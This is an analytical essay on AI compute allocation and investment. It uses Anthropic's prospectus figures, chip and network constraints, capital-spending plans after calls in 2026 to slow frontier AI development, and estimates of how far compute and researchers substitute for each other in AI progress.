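Firmer numbers came in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware used the accounts in it to estimate the split:

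| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The figures for paying customers are upper limits, presumably because the cost of serving them includes some expenses other than compute. For all of 2025, Gan calculates a limit of 38 percent, close to the 40 percent implied by the press reports. The last row includes the staff's everyday use of Claude, so capability research's share could still be below 64 percent, the level above which Gan would always move some of its compute to safety.

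A single compute total works best when the shares are steady, and they weren't. But the change doesn't show that Anthropic moved chips from customers to research. Spending on paying customers more than doubled over the year, so the company could have raised research's share by giving it most of the new chips. A slowdown that cuts research below its current level is a harder test of whether compute can move between uses.

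Safety research is harder to measure. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, and if "research" means roughly the same thing in the estimate as in the accounts, safety received about 4 percent of all compute, a little less than the 5 percent in Gan's model.

If Anthropic halved everything in the last row except safety research, it would free about 31 percent of its compute. Moving all of that to one use would multiply safety compute by nearly nine or roughly double the compute for paying customers.

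### One pool of chips

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs to research, model development, customers or internal use. According to Gan, it plans and assesses this compute as a whole, not by individual workload.

There is direct evidence that Anthropic uses some of the same chips for both inference and training. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at Project Rainier, a cluster spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips ran inference. In the evenings, Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day when demand for inference rose.

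So the same chips can switch between training and inference within hours. To pause a training run, engineers save the model's weights and the rest of the training state, then load them later. But this example involved only part of one cluster, and Anthropic already knew that customers would need the chips the next morning, so it doesn't show that a company could move a third of its compute for a year.

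Moving work between different kinds of chips takes more effort. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic uses to place each workload on Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips. Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment to build. How easily compute can move therefore depends partly on the company, and a smaller developer with the same chips might find moving work between them much harder.

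In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. The warning is weak evidence that this is likely, because companies include many hypothetical risks in a prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 in this one, across 93 pages. Still, software can only assign work to the chips and networks a company already has, and some of them suit one job better than another.

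### Why large training runs need a fast network

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their results. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights on 25,600 chips, arranged in 100 groups of 256. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After about ten seconds, each group has calculated a small correction to every weight. The groups must then average their corrections before any of them can continue, so that the copies stay identical.

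At two bytes per correction, each group has 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) to share. A common averaging method requires each group to send about 4 terabytes, twice that amount. If each group had a single connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, the exchange would take 80 seconds and the chips would be idle for most of the run. If every chip had its own connection at that speed, the exchange would take about 0.3 seconds. Large training runs therefore need a fast network that reaches every chip, which is easier to build when the chips are close together.

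Each of the 100 groups could serve different customers without exchanging anything with the others, and a typical question and answer come to only a few kilobytes of text. The chips inside a group still need fast connections if the model is too big for one chip, but the groups could be located in different states.

Compute is easier to move out of training than into it. A company can split a training cluster into 100 groups of chips that serve customers, wasting only some expensive networking. Combining 100 scattered groups into one training cluster is difficult, although training methods that exchange updates less often would help.

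A slowdown mostly requires moving compute from training to serving customers, which is easier than moving it the other way. The harder move matters when a pause ends. If a company spends the pause buying chips and networks suited to serving customers, some of them will be of little use for large training runs. The overhang would then be smaller than in Gan's scenario, where a fixed share of all new chips goes to capability research.

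### Memory and distance

Training and serving also make different demands on a chip's memory. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second. If each weight takes two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, the chip does one operation for every byte it reads. It would therefore perform about 3 trillion operations a second when answering one customer at a time, or 0.3 percent of its maximum. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after reading it once.

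A company can reduce this waste by answering many customers at once. In this example, about 330 simultaneous answers would keep the chip fully busy. But the chip must also store working data for each conversation, which fills its memory, and each customer may wait longer as conversations are added. Large, fast memory therefore matters more for serving customers, while arithmetic speed matters more for training.

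The number of operations a chip can perform is a poor guide to how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6x in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6x. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If most of that gain came from newer chips, older chips freed from training would add less capacity for serving customers than their share of total operations suggests.

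Distance matters less for serving customers than for training. A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a delay that someone waiting several seconds for an answer wouldn't notice. A remote training site could therefore serve most customers.

### Would anyone use the freed chips?

Hardware shouldn't be much of an obstacle to moving compute to safety research. Testing a model or studying its internals mostly means running it, which a training cluster can do. Experiments on how models learn to misbehave may need a training cluster anyway.

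A shortage of people seems a more likely obstacle. If researchers and compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, nine times the compute with the same number of researchers produces only 1.8 times as much safety research. If research instead grows with the square root of compute, it produces three times as much. Staff from capability research could help, since many skills overlap, but they would need time to learn the field and choose useful problems.

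Customers would probably use at least some of the freed compute. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys extra compute at short notice when this happens, typically at a higher cost per unit. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research, which means it values those chips more than the revenue they would earn.

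A shortage of compute at current prices doesn't show whether customers would use twice as much. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that the company's revenue growth has slowed. Quarterly revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but reportedly rose by less than 50% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Demand may be approaching saturation, or Anthropic may have had too few chips to grow faster.

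Anthropic's recent price cuts are also hard to interpret. In September, it said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, because of a lower price and greater efficiency. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to lower its prices, unless competitors force it to or greater efficiency lets it serve more customers with the same chips. If demand is close to saturation, Anthropic could probably still find users for the freed compute, but it would have to charge them less.

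Customers could also use some of that compute to advance capability. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. Giving chips to customers may therefore move some capability research to another company instead of stopping it.

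Chips can also move between companies. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini notes that these suppliers also compete with Anthropic and need compute for their own AI products. If Anthropic slowed its training and gave up some of this capacity, a supplier could use the chips to train a rival model. A single company's slowdown could then free a lot of compute without adding any to safety research or customer service. Rules that cover all the main developers would prevent much of this shift to rivals.

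### Some kinds of training achieve more per operation

Moving compute from one stage of training to another can change what it achieves. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI criticises adding up all training operations with equal weight. The sum combines pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, with reasoning training, a later stage that teaches the model to work through problems, often by rewarding successful attempts.

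Epoch AI's main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high had extra reasoning training, which probably used less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1-high scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, they scored 95 and 50 percent. Epoch AI expects that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

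The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI wasn't certain that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and because o1-high also generates more reasoning before it answers, so some of the improvement came from extra inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides a better comparison because the same model was tested before and after reasoning training. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 percent.

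The same limit on total training compute could allow very different amounts of progress, depending on how a company can use the compute. Suppose a regulator lets a company add 10 percent to the compute already used to train a model. If the company has done little reasoning training, using the extra compute for it could make the model much better at solving problems. If the company can only use the extra compute for pre-training, the model might hardly change. An aggregate model of compute investment would predict the same progress in both cases.

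The difference may have been unusually large in 2025, when companies had only recently started using much reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew 4x to 5x a year. If reasoning compute started at a tenth of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about five months. Companies also have a reason to shift compute until an extra operation is worth about the same in either stage, and simply adding the two stages' compute would then be accurate for small changes.

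Distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also make a compute total misleading. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities while using only 3 percent as much training compute. Regulators typically count only the smaller model's compute, so a company that couldn't start large training runs might still improve its small models by distilling a large one it already had.

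Some capability research runs well on chips meant for serving customers. Reasoning training requires a model to produce many attempts at each problem, which is inference. Generating synthetic training data is also inference, and for one model, phi-4, it used about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. A regulator therefore can't assume that chips better suited to inference aren't being used for capability research.

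### What Anthropic's delays can tell us

A real delay in training, such as the one Anthropic disclosed, could show where freed compute goes. Delaying a training run frees training chips, at least for a while. Gan reports that the company has also delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. A delayed release comes after training has finished, so it frees no training chips, but it postpones the demand for chips to serve the new model.

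Anthropic's published costs can't show how it used its chips while a training run was delayed. The costs combine training, experiments, safety research and internal use, so moving chips from the delayed run to safety research would leave the total unchanged. Idle chips wouldn't show up in the total either, because Anthropic records the expense when compute becomes available to it, and its spending didn't rise and fall with demand in the same period.

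To find out whether compute can move from one use to another, researchers would need regular records from before, during and after a delay, showing how many chips each use received and how many stood idle. They would also need to know how many people changed jobs. Anthropic's estimate for safety research suggests that the company can produce some of this information, although the estimate covers only one week and uses rough labels.

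Independent auditors could collect better records, but so far they may have little reason to. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to independent audits of their internal controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or specify which other use that compute should come from.

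## Whether slower training reduces investment in chips and data centres

Chips freed by slower training help safety researchers for only a few years unless the company keeps replacing them. Gan's model and most others that divide compute between uses take the total as given, but if slower training led companies to order fewer chips, safety research might get a larger share of a total that had stopped growing.

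### Chips wear out long before buildings do

Spending on compute buys assets with very different lifetimes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that about 65 percent of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a review of the largest technology companies' capital expenditure, quotes these figures. The accounting firm PwC, quoted by Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, describes a data centre as mainly a recurring purchase of chips, with a building to house them.

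Six years may overstate how long the chips last. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Kshirsagar's research centre, gives estimates of one to three years, partly because heat and electrical stress damage chips and partly because newer chips make them uncompetitive. For example, Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. But the H100 has been on sale since 2022, and the asset manager Invesco reported in September 2026 that the H100's rental price still pointed to healthy demand. Customers evidently keep paying for old chips while chips are scarce.

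These lifetimes determine how sharply orders fall when a company needs a smaller stock. Suppose a company maintains 100 units of chips that last five years and 100 units of buildings and power equipment that last 25 years. It then decides it needs 10 percent less of both.

| | Chips | Buildings and power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly orders before the cut | 20 | 4 |
| Orders in the first year after the cut | 10 | 0 |
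| Yearly orders once the stock has settled at 90 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Time for the stock to fall to 90 with no orders | 6 months | 2.6 years |

Chip orders fall by half for a year and then nearly recover, while orders for buildings stop for more than two years and the company still has more buildings than it needs. A model with only one kind of capital would not show this difference.

Fast growth lowers the share of spending that goes on replacement. The investment firm Research Affiliates calculates that if AI hardware has an economic life of two years, more than four fifths of the money spent on it goes on replacement. That can hold only if the stock of hardware grows slowly. If a company's stock loses half its value each year but the company still doubles it annually, only a third of its orders are for replacement. The rest are for expansion, and these are the orders that a slowdown puts at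 risk.

### Two speeds of adjustment

*The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) models an economy with two assets, AI capacity and conventional capital, using parameters chosen to match advanced economies. If something lowers the stock of AI capacity that companies want in the long run, half of the gap between the actual and desired stock closes in about seven quarters. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

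After $q$ quarters, the share of the gap in AI capacity that has closed is

$$1 - 2^{-q/7}$$

This comes to 33 percent after one year, 45 percent after 18 months and 63 percent after two and a half years. The last figure casts doubt on Gan's view that it is reasonable to assume a fixed path for compute for that long.

How much that matters depends on the size of the gap. Rice finds that a compute tax of two percentage points would eventually make the stock of AI capacity about a fifth smaller. If a lasting limit on training reduced the return on compute by as much as this tax, the stock would be about 7 percent smaller after one year and 13 percent smaller after two and a half years. This loss is small compared with the gain from Gan's customer-funded plan, which nearly triples safety research's share. But a safety team whose share stayed at 5 percent would have fewer chips.

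Chip makers would notice the change much sooner than safety researchers. If chips last five years, a 7 percent fall in the stock over a year means buying about a third fewer new chips that year. Rice makes the more general point that investment in short-lived hardware can swing widely while the stock hardly changes.

Rice's half-life is only a rough guide to AI companies, because it describes an economy adjusting to a new long-run level, and these companies have been expanding very fast. People would also respond less to a pause they expected to end soon than to a permanent limit.

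### Why larger projects take longer

A data centre that opens during a pause is usually one that a company approved long before it. Epoch AI estimates how long companies wait for compute at different scales, using figures up to mid-2025:

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
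| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

By these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Epoch AI argues that this will slow the growth of compute because investors proceed in steps. They pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next tenfold increase. The planner in *GATE*, by contrast, invests trillions of dollars at once. As each step takes longer, the next decision comes later. On its 2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the accumulated delays move this to about 2035.

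Training compute can temporarily grow faster than total compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expected this to sustain growth of 5x a year in training compute for one or two more years. Suppose training starts with a fifth of a company's compute and the total grows 2.2x a year, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Training would then take 45 percent of the total after one year and need 103 percent after two, so its growth would have to slow shortly before the end of the second year. Experiments and customers would share whatever compute remained. An outsider who watched only the training runs before then would not see that investment was slowing.

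The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget for 2026, and according to Fitzgerald, capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was 84 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Epoch AI itself acknowledged that lead times might grow by as little as four months for each tenfold increase. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years.

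Slower training could affect investment through the same steps. If investors want to see what the next model earns before they pay for the next data centre, delaying the model delays the data centre too. But a one-year pause is shorter than the lead time for a very large site. A company that expects training to restart has good reason to keep building, because if it cancelled the site, it would not have it when training restarted.

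A company could also finish the building and power supply but put off buying the chips. Once the pause ended, filling the building would take around six months instead of two or three years, and the chips would be newer and faster. This would be bad for safety research, because safety researchers would have fewer chips during the pause and capability research could still expand quickly afterwards. An aggregate model would record lower investment and predict a slower restart.

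### Orders already placed

Contracts delay the response further. Chang (2026) reported in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* that Alphabet had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026) that these covered chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences. The total had grown by almost $500 billion since March. About $201 billion was due within a year, and the remaining three quarters was due later.

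Alphabet's purchase commitments had reached $924 billion by the end of September, and it owed another $152 billion for leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Some of these payments extend beyond 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Anthropic has nearly $520 billion of infrastructure commitments, and in September Invesco saw no sign that Anthropic had changed them.

A company that has committed to paying for chips gains by using them for anything that earns more than the cost of running them. These commitments therefore make slower training less likely to leave chips idle, provided the chips suit other work. They also make a fall in investment harder to detect, because for the first year or two a company's spending would mostly reflect decisions it made before the slowdown. Its new contracts would be a better indicator.

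Alphabet's new contracts suggest rising investment, but most of the third quarter came before September's calls for a slowdown. Contracts also don't fully guarantee investment. Companies can renegotiate them or resell capacity, and a supplier with commitments of its own loses money if an AI developer can't pay.

### Would demand hold up?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Investors spent the next few days arguing about how this would affect spending on chips.

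Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought a real slowdown in training would sharply cut investment in chips and data centres. Luria expected the largest technology companies to stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow rose because it kept using the ones it had. Invesco likewise counts better models as one of two main sources of demand for compute, alongside wider use.

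The size of the current investment supports Luria's argument. The economists Wachter and Wachter find that it makes sense only if investors expect profits to grow in proportion. Kshirsagar estimates that US companies will spend $2.88 trillion on servers and similar equipment from 2025 to 2030. Repaying that over six years would take $480 billion a year, before running costs or any profit. He compares this with three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, for how much AI will add to the US economy in 2030. The repayment would take 89 percent of the gain in the modest scenario and 17 percent in the substantial one. If a long slowdown moved investors' expectations from the substantial scenario towards the modest one, much of the planned spending would look unprofitable. A one-year delay probably wouldn't have that effect.

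Others expected little change. In *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026), Billy Leung of Global X argued that slower progress would give companies more time to earn money from what they had already built. An analyst at SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that existing models could keep serving customers (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Invesco expected developers to keep distilling the best current models into cheaper ones, which would bring in more users.

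Cheaper models don't necessarily increase demand for chips, though. Meta expects its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If the saving comes from using less compute for each answer, people would have to use Muse more than ten times as much before Meta needed extra chips to run it.

City Journal's *Worried About AI?* (2026) goes further and claims that slowing frontier development "will require more computing power, not less". Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of this claim. Serving customers took up at most 34 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Over the previous year, spending on customers had grown 2.65x and total compute spending 3.84x. The test assumes that those rates could continue for another year and compares the result with a freeze on research and internal use. A second version of the freeze raises safety research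 to a quarter of the total, the minimum in the AI Futures Project's proposal. The calculation treats spending as a measure of chips and assumes that a fifth of them wear out each year.

| | Compute at the end of the year | New chips needed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year | 100 | 79 |
| Next year, no slowdown | 384 | 304 |
| Next year, research and internal use frozen | 156 | 76 |
| The same, with safety research raised to 25 percent | 202 | 122 |

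Both sides are partly right. With research frozen, the company still ends the year with over 50 percent more compute, and it orders about as many chips as the year before. But it orders 75 percent fewer than it would have without the slowdown. A supplier that had built factories for the larger number of orders would be in serious trouble.

Safety work could also support investment. If it rose to a quarter of the total, the company would need 46 more units of chips, but safety research brings in little revenue directly, so customers or investors would have to pay for the extra chips.

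The least certain assumption is that customers' compute use would keep growing 2.65x a year without better models to attract them. If the figure were 1.5x, Anthropic would need only 37 new units, less than half of the previous year's orders. Growth of 3.84x in the total is also hard to sustain, so the gap between the two paths is probably smaller than the table shows. A slowdown at one company might also increase orders elsewhere. The analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up.

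### How markets reacted

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3 percent and an index of semiconductor companies lost almost 6 percent in the morning. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1 and 2 percent, while Amazon fell slightly. These movements fit Luria's view that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips and help those that buy them. The rise in Meta's shares also fits Ives's view, since a slowdown would give Meta time to catch up.

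It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to AI. Roytburg points out that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5 percent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Higher rates reduce the present value of profits expected far in the future, as most AI profits are. Burgess and colleagues add that US chip shares had already fallen 14 percent since the Nasdaq 100's record in June.

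Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 percent the same day. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman had just said OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026, which could explain some of the fall.

### Spending plans since September

Six weeks later, the four largest spenders published their results. Fitzgerald compares their plans for 2026 with those from July:

| Planned capital expenditure for 2026 | July | October |
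|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft made the only cut, which it attributed to other firms delivering capacity late. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them in 2027 unless companies seriously slow AI development.

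Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal, yet his company SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Pacing has had no visible effect on spending plans. That isn't strong evidence that a real slowdown would have none, because the companies have barely slowed down. Luria said in September, after OpenAI's summer pause had ended, that he wouldn't believe in a slowdown until the developers announced a moratorium on training. Much of the 2026 spending was also under contract before Amodei wrote his essay, so plans for 2028 would be better evidence.

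Financing has had a much clearer effect on share prices. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value on the day after most of them reported. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall to the cost of their AI investment and, in Alphabet's case, to slower growth in search revenue. Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta $95 billion.

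Local opposition is a third influence, and it affects buildings and power more than chips. After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reported that economists and investors expected data centres to become slower and more expensive to build. Sites that already have permits should go ahead. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects investment to ease for another reason that does not depend on slower training: AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify the current rate.

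The three influences may be harder to separate in future. When the large technology companies paid for data centres out of their own profits, their managers could ignore investors who doubted the plan. Three of the four now spend more than their operations bring in, and developers such as Anthropic also depend on outside money. If investors came to believe that a slowdown would last, they could charge more for funding or withhold it, and investment might then fall even at companies that wanted to keep building.

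In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) shows how optimistic valuations can leave an economy with permanently more capital, even if the valuations later fall. AI capital shifts income towards people who save a lot, and their saving makes further investment cheaper. In Caballero's model, a loss of confidence does less damage after companies have built the capital than before. A slowdown that began after the current building boom might therefore leave safety researchers with more compute than one that interrupted it.

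## How far software progress depends on experiment compute

A slowdown usually leaves a company with fewer chips for experiments than it would otherwise have had. How much this slows capability gains depends partly on how well researchers, human or AI, can make up for the missing experiments.

Economists often represent this with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is constant:

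$$F = \left(\gamma\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is research effort, $E$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table below starts from one unit of each input with equal weights, then adds labour with compute fixed.

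| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10x the labour | With 1,000x the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | No ceiling |

The same figures also give the effect of losing compute. Scaling both inputs by the same factor scales effort by that factor, so if a company loses nine tenths of its experiment compute, its remaining effort is a tenth of the figure in the second column. That is 18 percent of its original effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 32 percent at 1 and 46 percent at 2.58.

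A thousandfold increase in labour sounds absurd for people but not for AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers. Better software lets the company run more copies of it on the same chips, and the copies improve the software further. Software efficiency, $A$, grows at a rate proportional to $F^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, where $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. As before, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

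- if $\sigma$ is above 1, when $\lambda > \beta$
- if $\sigma$ equals 1, when $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$
- if $\sigma$ is below 1, only when $\beta$ is negative, so that ideas get easier to find.

For example, with $\lambda$ at 0.8, $\beta$ at 0.6 and equal weights, progress accelerates only if $\sigma$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues' simpler model of time horizons rules out this kind of acceleration by assumption, whereas here it depends on $\sigma$, which researchers can try to measure.

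### Estimating the elasticity from company data

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest combination of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wants. If $w$ is the cost of an employee and $r$ is the price of compute, the cheapest combination satisfies

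$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 3 times as much compute per employee, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. With an elasticity of 2.58, it uses about 380 times as much, and compute takes a far larger share. The elasticity is the slope of the relationship between relative prices and compute per employee.

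Wage data came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for the years available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. The data provider PitchBook supplied headcounts, which don't separate researchers from other employees.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest estimate was for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

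On these data, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee.

### Why frontier-scale experiments reverse the answer

In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu replace experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. They changed this assumption because, as models grow, a test that was large enough for an older model may no longer show whether a method works at the frontier.

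This reverses the trend in prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier becomes ten times more expensive. Companies' growing spending on compute then suggests that researchers and compute are complements, because companies are spending more on the input that has become more expensive. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

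| Data or method | Elasticity using compute | Elasticity using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar across the checks, but the last row differs because 0.89 is below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value of 1.

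Both specifications are hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on the assumed ratio of one third, which makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Once the regression accounts for training compute, headcount is the only part of compute per employee that can still vary. The near-zero result therefore shows little more than that headcount didn't follow relative prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

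### Replies to the estimates

A critic pointed out that the method values OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that understating compute by a constant factor wouldn't bias the elasticity, but accepted that the gap should make people less confident in the estimates. He also agreed that companies may not choose the cheapest combination of inputs in the way the method assumes. For instance, hiring quickly is expensive, and large chip buyers may get discounts.

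The most damaging reply is that if better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. The price of effective compute therefore fell even faster than chip prices. When Whitfill allowed for this by assuming that software efficiency doubled every eight months, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, the same figure as in the table's last row. That is close to the 0.87 in the AI Futures Model, which relies on surveys of researchers.

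This correction weakens the evidence that compute and labour are substitutes, but it also makes a shortage of chips less of an obstacle. In the corrected model, better software provides more experiments as well as more AI researchers, so neither input has to stay fixed. Whitfill concluded that if returns to research are high enough for both training and inference efficiency, progress can accelerate even when the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1. However, the two efficiencies might not improve together, because experiments mostly involve training while AI researchers run on inference, and the slower one would then limit progress.

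Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published before the paper, gives a reason to doubt an elasticity near zero. Over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been a strict bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

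Forethought reports that estimates from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. It argues that AI research is more flexible than manufacturing, because researchers can test ideas at smaller scale, stop failing experiments early or work on improvements that need few experiments. The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought therefore favours a range from 0.83 to 1 and expects the choice within that range to matter little at first. The first table only partly supports this expectation. Ten times the labour gives 2.8x at the low end of the range and 3.2x at the high end, but a thousand times the labour gives 10x and 32x.

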